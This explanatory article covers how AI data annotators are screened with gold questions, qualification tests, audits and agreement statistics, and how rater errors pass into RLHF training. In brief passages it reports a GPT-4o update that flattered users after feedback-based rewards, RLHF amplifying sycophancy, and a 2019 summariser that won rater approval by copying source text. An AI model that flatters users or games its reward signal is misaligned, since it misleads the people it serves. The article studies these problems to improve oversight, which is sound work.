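# Screening AI data annotators with gold questions, qualification tests and credentials

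## What a screen for annotators can check

AI companies train and test their models partly on judgments they pay people to make. The industry calls these people annotators, or raters when the task is to judge something. Some are crowdworkers who pick up small tasks on an online marketplace. Others are contractors, and since 2023 companies have also hired people based on their degrees and professions. Companies often never meet their annotators, so they screen them, mainly with known-answer questions hidden in the work, tests before hiring, audits of finished work, and checks of degrees and professions.

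Bad judgments still get through. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) collects estimates of the share of wrong labels in some widely used datasets. The estimates are about 6% for the test portion of CoNLL-2003, where annotators marked names in text; about 24% for TACRED, which covers relations between people and things; and perhaps as high as 30% for GoEmotions, which covers feelings.

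### What annotators produce

The simplest thing an annotator produces is a label, such as "spam" for a message or "angry" for a sentence. In a preference comparison, the annotator reads two model answers to the same question and picks the better one. Annotators also write answers themselves, as examples of what the model should have written, and some write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a person or another model later uses to grade answers. HealthBench, a widely used test of medical answers, has physician-written rubrics in which each criterion is worth between -10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used these rubrics to grade Google's AI-written search summaries. The grading used 41,180 criteria, with a median of 12 per question, and about 30% of them described things a good answer should leave out.

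Some projects hire people to read a medical question that someone typed into a chatbot and choose the better of two AI answers. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 7,034 medical questions with paired answers from public collections and asked three physicians to judge each pair. Ordinary users had already chosen the better answer for many of the questions, and the physicians matched their choices only 60 to 64% of the time.

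That gap is one reason to pay for physicians. Another is that participants in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers.

### How a wrong judgment becomes a training target

The developer trains the model to reproduce annotators' written answers, so if an annotator writes down the wrong dose, the model learns the wrong dose. A wrong reference answer has a similar effect in tasks with a checkable result, where a program rewards the model for matching the reference. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes faults in the checking program, which engineers can often fix, from wrong reference answers, which it calls a persistent bottleneck.

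Preference comparisons shape a model less directly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. Annotators rank model outputs, and the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same output. The developer then trains a reward model, which predicts how highly raters would score any answer, and finally adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well.

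Training can amplify a mistake that most raters make. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which puts the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Suppose A is the worse answer but three raters in four prefer it. The fitted d is then the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the ideal result of the last step: the model's old probability for each answer, multiplied by e^(βr) and rescaled, where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly training favors higher scores. If the model used to give A and B equally often, it now gives A three times as often as B at β = 1, and nine times as often, or 90% of the time, at β = 2.

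If a fifth of the raters click at random, the share choosing A drops from 75% to 70%, and A still wins. Random clicking only narrows A's lead, but a mistake that most raters share can reverse the result. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that a preference label shows which answer the rater preferred but not why, so the reward model can learn the raters' bad habits along with their good judgment. Shapira and colleagues analyse this problem for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. If raters favour agreeable answers, the learned reward can favour them too, and training can then make the model more agreeable.

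OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release. The company's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem and that user feedback had likely amplified it. The users were customers rather than hired raters, so they had not been screened, but screening probably would not have helped, because they were presumably paying attention and liked the agreeable answers.

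### Seven properties

"Is this a good rater?" is really several questions, and a person can pass on one and fail on the next.

| What the buyer wants to know | How it can go wrong in the medical project |
|---|---|
| The person is who they say they are | A physician opens the account and a cousin does the work |
| They hold the credential | The licence has lapsed, or belongs to somebody else |
| They pay attention | The rater clicks on the longer answer without reading either |
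| They can do this task | A surgeon cannot tell good advice on infant fever from bad |
| They share the buyer's standard | The rater rewards reassurance, and the buyer wanted caution |
| They work as well when unobserved | The rater slows down for anything that looks like a test |
| The answer is their own | The rater pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its verdict |

Honest professionals with credentials can still apply different standards. For *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health chatbots for patients, eight licensed clinicians scored conversations on scales from 1 to 5. Before the real scoring, they did three practice rounds, each followed by an analysis of their disagreements, to align their expectations.

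Passing an attention check also doesn't prove that a worker did the task themselves. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) spent almost £800 on crowdworkers, filtered them beforehand, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing a deliberately simple attention check. Only 24% passed. Two language models, Gemma3 and o3-mini, also passed, so a worker who had secretly used a chatbot might have looked careful.

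Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, treat unobserved work as an economic problem. The rater chooses a level of effort knowing that the buyer can inspect only a sample. In their model, adding checks does not necessarily increase effort, because it also makes the outcome easier to predict, and a rater facing a fixed pass mark can then reduce effort to just above the level needed to pass. Effort may also drop without the rater deciding to reduce it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that working conditions systematically change the rater's state and, as a result, the rater's judgments.

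Buyers don't always want a shared standard, unlike the other items in the table. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers are then free to overrule them. They may supply independent evidence, as a physician does about a drug. Or they may hold some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public might. A buyer that rejects every rater who disagrees with it treats them all as extensions of its own judgment, which defeats the purpose if it hired physicians to learn something it didn't know.

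### Six tools, and when buyers use them

Buyers can use credentials and qualification tests before hiring. A credential is a degree, licence or job history that an applicant offers as evidence of expertise, and the buyer can check it without looking at any of the applicant's judgments. In crowdwork, a worker's track record serves as a more modest credential. *MultiEmo-Bench* (2026), a dataset of emotional reactions to images, admitted only workers with at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 95%. Klie and colleagues cite an analysis that found no clear relation between such filters and the quality of the work, and that recommends a pilot study or a qualification test instead.

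A qualification test is a set of tasks that applicants must pass before they get paid work. The buyer compares their answers with known ones or has experts judge them. The pass mark can be very high. *RiskCueBench* (2026), a dataset about early signs of danger in videos, gave crowdworkers 50 videos that experts had already labelled and kept those who agreed with the experts on more than 98% of the categorical labels and more than 90% of the rest. If each video carried one categorical label, a crowdworker who differed from the experts on just one of them would fail. The final team had seven people.

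During the work, buyers use gold items and attention checks. A gold item is a task whose correct answer the buyer already knows, mixed in with the ordinary tasks to measure the annotator's accuracy. The statistics for this date back to 1979. Appen, a data-labelling company, calls gold items test questions. It uses them first in an entry quiz and then at random through the job, and removes contributors whose accuracy falls below a threshold. The same item can therefore be used in a qualification test and later as a hidden gold item.

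An attention check is an item that anyone who reads it will get right, so it detects carelessness rather than lack of skill. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes a large collection of preference comparisons from five countries, gives a clear example. The prompt asks for a high-school science essay, and only one response is an essay; the others are about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Such items made up 9.4% of the tasks in the training phase, and anyone who failed two of them was excluded.

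In a spot audit, someone the buyer trusts reviews a sample of the annotators' finished work. Dividing the errors found by the items inspected gives an estimated error rate. An audit can also assess work that has no single right answer. In the five-country project, auditors read the annotators' written reasons for their choices in a random sample of more than a thousand conversations and graded the reasons high, medium or low. A group of annotators could leave the training phase only if at least 85% of its reasons were graded medium or high.

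Agreement is how often annotators give the same answer to the same item. The buyer computes it after several people have judged the same items. Raw percentages overstate agreement, since two people flipping coins to choose between A and B will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by one minus the chance agreement. The coin-flippers score 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. In *ClinAlign*, all three physicians agreed on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time on average. The chance-corrected figure for the three was 0.47, which counts as moderate.

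### Reliability and validity

A judgment is reliable if the same rater would make it again later or another rater would make it too. It is valid if it captures what the buyer meant to measure. A rater in the medical project who always picks the longer answer is perfectly reliable. Two such raters would agree on every item, giving a kappa of 1, even though their ratings measure nothing medical. Klie and colleagues note that validity requires reliability, but that reliability alone is not enough.

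Annotators can fail in this way without being lazy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes annotators who must choose the more "helpful" answer. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each can be sincere and consistent, so repeating the question will never reveal that they interpret it differently. Low reliability also does damage. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much those annotators had affected the verdicts, but not that the remaining annotators were right.

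### False pass and false fail

Any screen can admit someone it should reject (a false pass) or reject someone it should admit (a false fail). Suppose the medical project hides two gold items in a batch and requires both to be right. A rater who answers by flipping a coin passes one time in four, while a careful rater who is right on 92% of such items fails about 15% of the time.

Liu and colleagues tested gold questions in a small experiment. They recruited 90 people, who each made nine comparisons, choosing the safer of two answers. Two of the nine were gold questions. For half of the people, the gold questions looked like all the others. Those who got both right were correct on 92.2% of their remaining comparisons, against 81.1% for those who missed at least one. For the other half, the gold questions contained an instruction telling the rater which answer to select, and the gap was narrower,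 90.3% against 83.3%. Gold questions that blend in seem to distinguish better between more and less accurate raters, although seven ordinary comparisons per person is limited evidence. A buyer who dismissed everyone who missed one of these questions would also have lost many correct judgments, since that group was still right about 81% of the time.

### Items with an answer and items without

Screening is easiest when the buyer knows the right answer, as it sometimes does in the medical project. Suppose someone taking the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. Answer A says yes, and answer B warns of bleeding. The buyer can confirm in any drug reference that B is right, so the pair would make a good gold item.

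In another example, a parent asks about a toddler with a mild fever, and both AI answers are accurate. Answer A is long and reassuring, while Answer B is brief and starts with the signs that the child needs to go to hospital. An annotator can't look up which is better in a reference book, and competent physicians may well disagree.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 29,511 cases in which two or more physicians had decided whether an answer met a criterion, and found that they disagreed in 22.5% of them. The physicians tended to agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and to disagree on borderline ones. Some of that pattern arises because the study judged quality from the same votes, but a weaker version remained after a check designed to remove the overlap. Bad raters did not explain the disagreement, since dropping the votes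 of seven outlying physicians lowered the rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

How consistently physicians rate also depends on what they are judging. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), two patient actors each went through the same ten consultation scenarios. Ratings of history taking and of red flags, the symptoms that signal danger, were similar for both actors. Ratings of how clearly the doctor explained things and dealt with the patient's concerns were less similar, though this may be partly because the conversations themselves differed.

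Comparing a single pair of answers can involve both kinds of question, such as whether a dose is correct and which tone is better, which is a matter of judgment. Coyne advises splitting such tasks into separate dimensions and treating each on its own terms. Gold items can come only from the checkable part. Liu and colleagues want them to have certain answers, and Appen tells its customers to skip rows that are too subjective or too difficult. A rater's gold score in the medical project therefore measures performance on questions like the one about warfarin, and the buyer has to guess how well it predicts performance on questions like the one about the toddler.

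## 1979 to 2018: comparing workers with one another, then with known answers

The oldest statistical method for checking annotators needs no answer key. Two clinicians can examine the same patient and record different things, and often nobody can find out afterwards who was right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each clinician's error rate from the clinicians' answers alone.

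Their data came from five anaesthetists, who read standard forms about 45 patients and rated each patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist went through all the forms three times, several weeks apart, so the data set in R Documentation's *Anaesthetist ratings for patient suitability for surgery* has 315 ratings instead of 225.

### Error rates without true answers

The method describes each rater by a table, usually called a confusion matrix, with one row for each true category and one column for each answer the rater could give. Each cell holds the probability that the rater gives that answer when that category is the true one, so each row adds up to 1. If the cell for "truly fit, called unfit" holds 0.4, the rater calls four in ten fit patients unfit.

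A single error rate would not show the direction of the errors. Two clinicians could be wrong equally often, one by accepting frail patients and the other by turning away healthy ones. Researchers applied a similar method to ten anaesthetists' judgments of 200 patients and could place each doctor on a scale from optimist to pessimist.

Filling in the matrices would be easy if the true categories were known, since it would only take counting. Working out the true categories would also be fairly easy if the matrices were known, because each answer could then get the weight it deserves. Dawid and Skene knew neither, so they used an algorithm called expectation-maximisation (EM), which starts from a guess and alternates between the two problems. The data-labelling company Toloka still offers a version, and Toloka's *DawidSkene* lists the steps:

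1. Estimate the probability of each possible true label for every item, using the raters' answers and the current matrices.
2. Estimate the matrices again, using the raters' answers and those probabilities.

The program repeats both steps until the numbers settle. Dawid and Skene described the procedure as "slow but sure".

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, give the formula for the first step. For each category k, it multiplies the share of all items that belong to k by each rater's probability of giving the answer they gave if k were true. It then divides each category's result by the sum of the results.

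Suppose three clinicians, A, B and C, each judge whether the same 20 patients are fit for surgery. By majority vote, ten patients are fit and ten are unfit. Comparing each clinician's judgments with the majority's gives the first set of matrices.

| Clinician | Calls a fit patient fit | Calls an unfit patient unfit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| B | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| C | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

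Clinician A called one patient fit, while B and C called the same patient unfit. A majority vote would label the patient unfit, but the formula gives 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.036 for fit and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.036 for unfit, so the patient has a 50% chance of being fit. C's "unfit" vote carries little weight because C also calls many fit patients unfit.

In the second step, this patient counts as half fit and half unfit, and the other patients' probabilities shift a little. A's matrix now shows slightly higher accuracy on unfit patients. In the next round, the patient's chance of being fit rises to 63%, and it keeps rising after that.

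Estimates from small data sets can be unreliable, though. With four categories, each matrix has 12 numbers to estimate, because the last number in each row follows from the other three. Five anaesthetists need 60 such numbers, plus three for the shares of patients in each category, and all 63 have to be estimated from 315 ratings. Pullin and colleagues point out that EM often returns probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as it did for some of the 1979 estimates. A zero means the anaesthetist could never make a particular mistake, which is a strong conclusion to draw from 45 patients.

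Their own software avoids this by adding prior information. By default, it treats each rater roughly as if they had already judged eight items in every category and got 60% of them right. This also builds in the assumption that raters are usually better than chance. The method needs an assumption like this because swapping "fit" and "unfit" in all the estimated true labels, and adjusting the matrices to match, would explain the answers equally well.

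### When raters make the same mistake

Multiplying the raters' probabilities together is correct only if their errors are independent, meaning that one rater's answer doesn't help predict another's once the true category is known. Real raters have often read the same textbooks and had the same teachers, so they may make the same mistakes.

Suppose A and B trained under a consultant who wrongly taught them to turn away anyone with mild asthma. They agree on all 20 patients. C disagrees with them about the four who have mild asthma, and C is right. The algorithm starts from the majority vote, so A and B get perfect matrices and C appears to be right on only 16 patients. The next round changes nothing, since two perfect matrices leave no doubt about any patient. C is the best clinician of the three but ends up with the worst score, and adding more of the consultant's former students wouldn't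 help.

Difficult items cause a milder version of the same problem. Everyone who reads a badly filled-in form is more likely to make a mistake, so raters' errors tend to fall on the same items. The standard model can't account for this because it gives each rater the same error rates on every item in a category. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, add terms for how difficult an item is, how well it separates good raters from bad ones, and how easy it is to guess. They argue that the standard model misses features of real rating data, and that this biases AI models trained on the results.

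Adding a term for difficulty probably wouldn't correct C's low score. A and B agree on all four asthma patients, so those patients don't look difficult. Someone needs a source outside the group to find out that C was right.

### How many strangers match one expert?

Biostatisticians wrote a good deal about these models over the following decades. The models became more relevant to AI researchers after Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005, a website where anyone could pay strangers a few cents to do a small task. According to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*, the site reportedly connected more than 500,000 workers at its peak. Amazon closed it on September 30, 2026.

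Before Mechanical Turk, researchers mostly paid trained people to label text, which was slow and expensive. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested whether untrained workers could replace trained ones. They collected ten answers for every item in five language tasks that experts had already labelled, a total of 21,690 labels for $25.82.

In the best-known part of the study, workers rated 100 news headlines for six emotions, such as anger and joy, and for how positive or negative each headline was overall. Six experts had already rated the same headlines. Snow and colleagues measured how closely a single expert's ratings followed those of the other experts, then how many workers' ratings they had to average to do as well. Across all seven scales, they needed an average of four workers.

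Single workers were clearly worse than single experts. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.43 with the experts' ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match, against about 0.60 for one expert compared with the others. Averaging the ratings of four workers raised the correlation to 0.61, and averaging ten raised it to 0.69. Matching one expert took two workers for anger, disgust or sadness, seven for joy and nine for surprise. For fear, even ten workers weren't enough.

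The result is narrower than the version people sometimes remember, that four crowdworkers equal one expert. The experts did not agree very closely about the headlines, so matching one of them was not very difficult. The study also compared an average of several workers with a single expert, and averaging several experts would presumably have improved on one expert too. Snow and colleagues had picked tasks they thought non-experts could learn easily, so the result does not show whether four crowdworkers could match one expert in a field such as anaesthesia.

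The crowd did very well on some of the other tasks. When ten workers voted on which of two events in a news text happened first, the majority was right 94% of the time. The best result was 89.7% on a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Experts had agreed with one another on 91% to 96% of the items in that data set, depending on the part.

In the last task, workers read 177 passages containing the word "president" and chose whether it meant the head of a company, the head of the United States or the head of another country. The majority disagreed with the experts' key only once, on a sentence about the Egyptian president visiting Libya. The workers voted nine to one against the key and were right, because it labeled him the head of a company.

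### Using known answers to weigh votes

Snow and colleagues also found that workers varied widely in quality, and that a fairly small number of them did much of the work. A careless worker who does many tasks can therefore damage a large part of a data set. The researchers used the same kind of confusion matrix as Dawid and Skene, but filled it in by comparing each worker's answers with a small set of expert labels. They didn't need an alternating algorithm because they already had the true answers for those items.

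The matrices then determine how much each vote counts. In a simplified version for yes/no questions, a worker with accuracy a gets a vote worth the natural logarithm of a/(1 − a). The vote is worth about 2.20 for a worker who is right 90% of the time, 0.85 for one who is right 70% of the time, and zero for one who guesses. One 90% worker therefore outvotes two 70% workers who disagree, but not three. A worker who is wrong more often than right gets a negative vote, so even someone who misread the instructions and swapped "yes" and "no" can supply useful information.

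Weighting votes this way raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 on the event-ordering task. Snow and colleagues used a numerical version of the method for the emotion ratings, where the gain was small.

It also solves part of the asthma problem. If the buyer has expert answers for some asthma patients, the buyer can see that A and B get those patients wrong and C gets them right. But this works only if the buyer thinks to include asthma patients and the experts who write the key did not train under the same consultant as A and B.

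### CrowdFlower's hidden test questions

Brendan O'Connor, second author on the 2008 paper, worked at Dolores Labs, a San Francisco company that had started the year before. It later changed its name to CrowdFlower and then to Figure Eight, and Appen bought it in 2019. Its platform made screening workers with known answers routine, and any customer could set up the screen without knowing the statistics.

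Contributors take the entry quiz, then encounter hidden gold items as they work. According to Appen's *Quality Management*, each page of work has five to ten rows, one of which is an unmarked gold item. When a contributor falls below the threshold, the platform removes them, excludes their judgments from the final results and collects replacements from someone still above it.

A contributor who has seen every gold item can't do any more work on that job, so the number of gold items limits how much each person can label. Suppose a customer writes 50 gold items and the quiz uses ten of them. If each page has one gold item and nine ordinary rows, the remaining 40 gold items are enough for 40 pages, and each contributor can label at most 360 ordinary rows.

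Gold items hidden on later pages might catch workers whom a test before hiring would miss, such as someone who concentrates for ten questions and then clicks at random, or who passes the test and hands the account to someone else.

In one published CrowdFlower job, experts first labelled a gold set, and contributors had to score above 70% on a quiz drawn from it. CrowdFlower then tested them at random during the work, removed anyone who fell below 70%, and treated all of that person's earlier answers as tainted. Each answer cost one cent, and the whole job cost about $500 and took about 15 hours. The contributors who remained answered 87% of the gold items correctly.

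That 87% probably overstates their accuracy a little, because the same gold items decided who stayed, and people who had been lucky on those items were more likely to stay. CrowdFlower also found that individual answers matched the combined answer for each item 78% of the time. That figure may also be somewhat high, since each person's own answer had helped to produce the combined one. The two figures measure different things, and a contributor who differs from the majority isn't necessarily wrong, but one would expect a gap in this direction if the gold items were clearer than the rest.

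### Writing good gold items, and enough of them

Appen tells customers to spread the correct answers evenly, so that about half of the gold items for a yes/no question have the answer "yes". Otherwise, a worker may pass without reading the questions. If eight of ten gold items have the answer "no" and the pass mark is eight, a worker who clicks "no" every time passes. With five of each, the same worker scores five and fails. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, by Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, describes an earlier study in which workers judged how relevant search results were, and an even spread of answers in the gold items gave the best results.

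Appen's other advice is as much about fairness to workers as about measurement. Customers should explain every gold answer, because contributors see the explanation when they get the item wrong. Customers can also accept more than one answer when an item is partly a matter of opinion.

Appen advises skipping hard or subjective rows, while Hettiachchi and colleagues want gold items to represent the whole data set, including edge cases and ambiguous items. Good workers will be penalized if a hard item has a doubtful answer key, but a set of easy items can't identify the workers who are good at hard ones. The buyer has to find items that are difficult for workers but whose answers the key writer is sure of, and finding them takes time.

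Gold items are also expensive in large numbers. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the number of gold items should be about the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, which means 20 gold items for 400 labels. The rule comes from research on numerical estimates, such as guessing a product's price. Appen's arrangement uses more gold items, at least 40 for a worker who labels 400 rows.

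In 2011 Oleson and colleagues proposed programmatic gold, in which a program makes gold questions by planting known errors in items whose correct answers are known. If the task is to check shop listings, for example, the program can take a listing with a verified phone number and swap in another shop's number, which changes the correct answer from "right" to "wrong phone number". One verified listing can produce many gold questions, each with a different error. The buyer can also choose which errors to plant, so if workers often overlook a wrong postcode, the program can make more questions with wrong postcodes.

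This works best when the buyer can describe the errors in advance. Changing a phone number is easy to automate, but making a headline sadder by a known amount would be harder. Workers might also learn to spot the artificial errors while missing natural ones, which are often less tidy.

Microsoft researchers were working on the same shortage. In *Crowdsourcing Gold-HIT Creation at Scale*, Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2013) described gold tasks as common in industry and suggested automating their creation through "adaptive exploration", in which a program uses the results so far to decide what to try next. They had tested it only in a simplified model. Appen suggests a simpler approach, reusing rows from a similar job where the result had high confidence. But if that confidence comes from earlier contributors agreeing, the asthma problem returns. A mistake most of them shared becomes part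 of the answer key, and the next contributor who answers that item correctly loses points.

### What a pass mark can do

Even with a perfect answer key, a short test often passes or fails the wrong workers. Suppose a quiz has ten yes/no gold items and applicants need eight correct answers to pass. If a worker answers each item correctly with probability a, independently of the other items, the chance of exactly k correct answers is C(10, k) × a^k × (1 − a)^(10 − k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of ten. The chance of passing is the sum of this formula's values for k = 8, 9 and 10.

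For a worker who is right 90% of the time, the three terms are 0.194, 0.387 and 0.349, which add up to a 93% chance of passing. A worker who is right 70% of the time has a 38% chance, and someone who flips a coin has a 5% chance. So the quiz is good at stopping guessers but much weaker at distinguishing honest workers who are 90% accurate from those who are 70% accurate.

If half the applicants are 90% workers and half are 70% workers, about 71% of those who pass will be the better kind. The table shows the effect of changing the test.

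| Test | 90% worker passes | 70% worker passes | Guesser passes | Share of the better kind among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 93% | 38% | 5% | 71% |
| 9 of 10 | 74% | 15% | 1% | 83% |
| 16 of 20 | 96% | 24% | 0.6% | 80% |
| 32 of 40 | 98% | 11% | under 0.1% | 90% |
| 8 of 10, with a tenth of the key wrong | 74% | 28% | 5% | 72% |

(The last column assumes equal numbers of 90% and 70% workers and no guessers.)

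Raising the pass mark to nine keeps out more of the weaker workers but also rejects a quarter of the good ones. A longer test improves both figures, which is the main statistical reason to keep testing people during the work. With one gold item per page, a worker has taken a 40-item test after 40 pages.

The last column also depends heavily on who applies. If one applicant in five is the better kind of worker, 38% of those who pass the original quiz will be too, compared with 96% if nine in ten applicants are. A buyer who sees good results from a quiz may simply have had good applicants. Allowing retakes also weakens the test, since a worker who answers 70% of items correctly has a 62% chance of passing at least once in two attempts on fresh items.

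The row with a faulty key assumes that each answer in the key has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. A worker who is right 90% of the time then matches the key on 82% of items, either because both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or because both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). The worker's chance of passing falls from 93% to 74%, so the buyer turns away about one good applicant in four. The buyer might not notice this by looking at the people who passed, because the share of good workers among them hardly changes.

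This assumes that errors in the key are random. If the person who wrote the key has a misconception, applicants who share it will score higher than they should, and those who know more than the key's author will score lower than they should. The "president" example suggests that when nine in ten workers reject a gold answer, somebody should check the answer before removing those workers.

A running threshold can also fail good workers. Suppose the limit is 70% and the quiz counts towards the running score. A contributor who enters with eight correct answers out of ten and misses the next two gold items has eight out of twelve, or 67%, and is removed. Bad luck can occasionally do this to a worker who answers 90% of items correctly.

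Ipeirotis (2011), in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, objected to cut-offs more generally, arguing that they create the wrong incentives and remove decent workers whose answers are still useful. The arithmetic supports the second point. If nine 70% workers answer the same yes/no question and make independent errors, their majority is right 90% of the time. At a cent per answer, that may be a good way to buy accuracy. Weighting the votes, as Snow and colleagues did, keeps these workers' answers while limiting the effect of their errors. But the buyer has to pay for several answers to every item, and extra answers don't help if the workers share a mistake.

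### Gold items that teach

Buyers usually keep gold items hidden so that workers can't treat them differently. Hettiachchi and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, tried what they call visible gold, where workers see the result of a check as soon as they answer but still don't know in advance which items are checks.

Workers drew a box around every human face in 140 photographs, which had between one and 14 faces each. The workers came from a group of more than 8,000 on Mechanical Turk who had already qualified for this sort of job. The score for each face was the area where the worker's box overlapped the correct box, as a percentage of the total area the two boxes covered. A perfect box scored 100 and a missed face scored zero. Under the ordinary arrangement, quality fell steadily as the number of faces per photograph rose.

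The researchers compared the ordinary arrangement with several standard ways of improving crowdwork.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary arrangement | 73.7 |
| Visible gold, about one item in five | 75.5 |
| Split each photograph into small jobs, with workers marking the faces first | 71.7 |
| Pay in proportion to the number of faces | 69.1 |
| Split into small jobs, with the faces marked from the answer key | 67.5 |
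| Pay a small fee, then a bonus for each correct face | 59.5 |
| Let several workers build on one another's boxes | 55.6 |

Visible gold was the only method that improved on the ordinary arrangement. The method with the 71.7 result was not clearly different from it, and the others were significantly worse. Paying for each face didn't help, though it seems fairer than paying a fixed price. When the pay varied, workers chose the photographs with the most faces first. Hettiachchi and colleagues suspect that workers in the bonus scheme saw the low guaranteed fee and didn't trust that they would get the rest.

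After each visible gold item, the worker saw how many faces they had missed, how many boxes matched no face, how accurate each box was, and the correct boxes next to their own. At this stage the researchers warned workers that poor results could exclude them from future tasks, but they blocked nobody and kept all the answers, so the improvement can't have come from removing people. The gold items most likely helped by teaching the workers. In an earlier experiment that the researchers cite, training with gold items improved performance by 5% across four kinds of task and made workers faster.

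But many workers in the visible-gold groups left after a few photographs, and Hettiachchi and colleagues think some left because they had run into the checks. If the careless workers left first, the average would rise even if nobody learned anything. Both effects benefit the buyer, and learning also benefits the worker, but the study can't completely separate them.

The timing of the checks mattered. When the researchers put all the visible gold at the start, like a qualification test, the average score was the same 75.5, but quality declined as people went on working, just as it did with no gold. Quality held steady when the checks continued throughout the job. It also held steady when checks were frequent at first and rarer later. In that schedule, gold appeared at positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, and after 50 items there was only one check for every 19 ordinary tasks. Over 100 tasks,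 this used gold for 11% of the work instead of 20%.

Their final version reached 79.3. It showed workers a running score, paid bonuses to those above certain levels, gave an extra gold item to anyone who failed one, and blocked people who failed three in a row if their average was also low enough. Most of the improvement was on photographs with many faces. The researchers changed all these things together, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed. In a separate comparison, offering a bonus instead of a warning had made no significant difference.

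When buyers teach with gold items, the examples they choose can push workers towards certain answers. A wrong key also does more harm when workers can see it, because everyone who sees the feedback may copy the mistake, whereas a wrong hidden key makes some workers lose their place. But workers who see the key can object to it. Hettiachchi and colleagues recommend giving workers a way to report bad gold items, which would probably have helped with the Egyptian president item.

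Visible gold also uses up the supply of gold questions, because a worker who has seen the feedback knows the item was a check. *All That Glitters Is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) showed that workers who pool information can recognise a limited set of hidden gold questions, even when the buyer randomises the set or generates the items by program.

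## From 2019: qualification tests for people who rate language models

Gold items work when somebody knows the answer. When OpenAI began training language models on people's preferences, many of the comparisons it needed had no right answer to look up, so its researchers tested raters by how often they agreed with the researchers' own opinions.

### Which of four summaries is best?

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied RLHF to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. For each comparison, a contractor working through the data-labelling company Scale AI read four texts by the model and picked the best. In some tasks the model continued a passage from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and in others it summarised Reddit posts or news articles.

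The researchers sent Scale instructions and about 100 comparisons they had made themselves. These were an unreliable answer key because the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. They agreed with Scale's raters 46% of the time on Reddit summaries and 38% on cheerful continuations. Corrected for chance in the same way as kappa, agreement was 0.47 among the researchers, and 0.28 and 0.17, respectively, between the researchers and the raters.

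Some of this disagreement comes from the training method. The reward model learns from several texts that one language model wrote for the same prompt, and these are often about equally good. Summaries can also have different faults. If one leaves out the main point and another gets a name wrong, the rater has to decide which fault is worse. Ziegler and colleagues found it hard to be consistent themselves, and they note that this makes bad raters difficult to spot. A rater who often disagrees with the researchers might be clicking at random, or might just consider a wrong name a more serious fault than they do.

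Some bad judgments got through. The trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Yet raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. Copying keeps a summary accurate, and raters were instructed to penalise inaccuracy but were told nothing about copying. The researchers also suspected that some raters mainly checked for copied text, which is quick to do, and admitted that their quality control had missed this. Scale had to check raters while training was under way, so a poor rater's choices could reach the reward model before anyone noticed.

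Ziegler and colleagues suggested that raters could describe what is wrong with a summary instead of choosing the best one, because their work would be easier to check. Two raters may disagree about which problem is the worst, but each can probably confirm that the other has found a real problem.

### The tests behind InstructGPT

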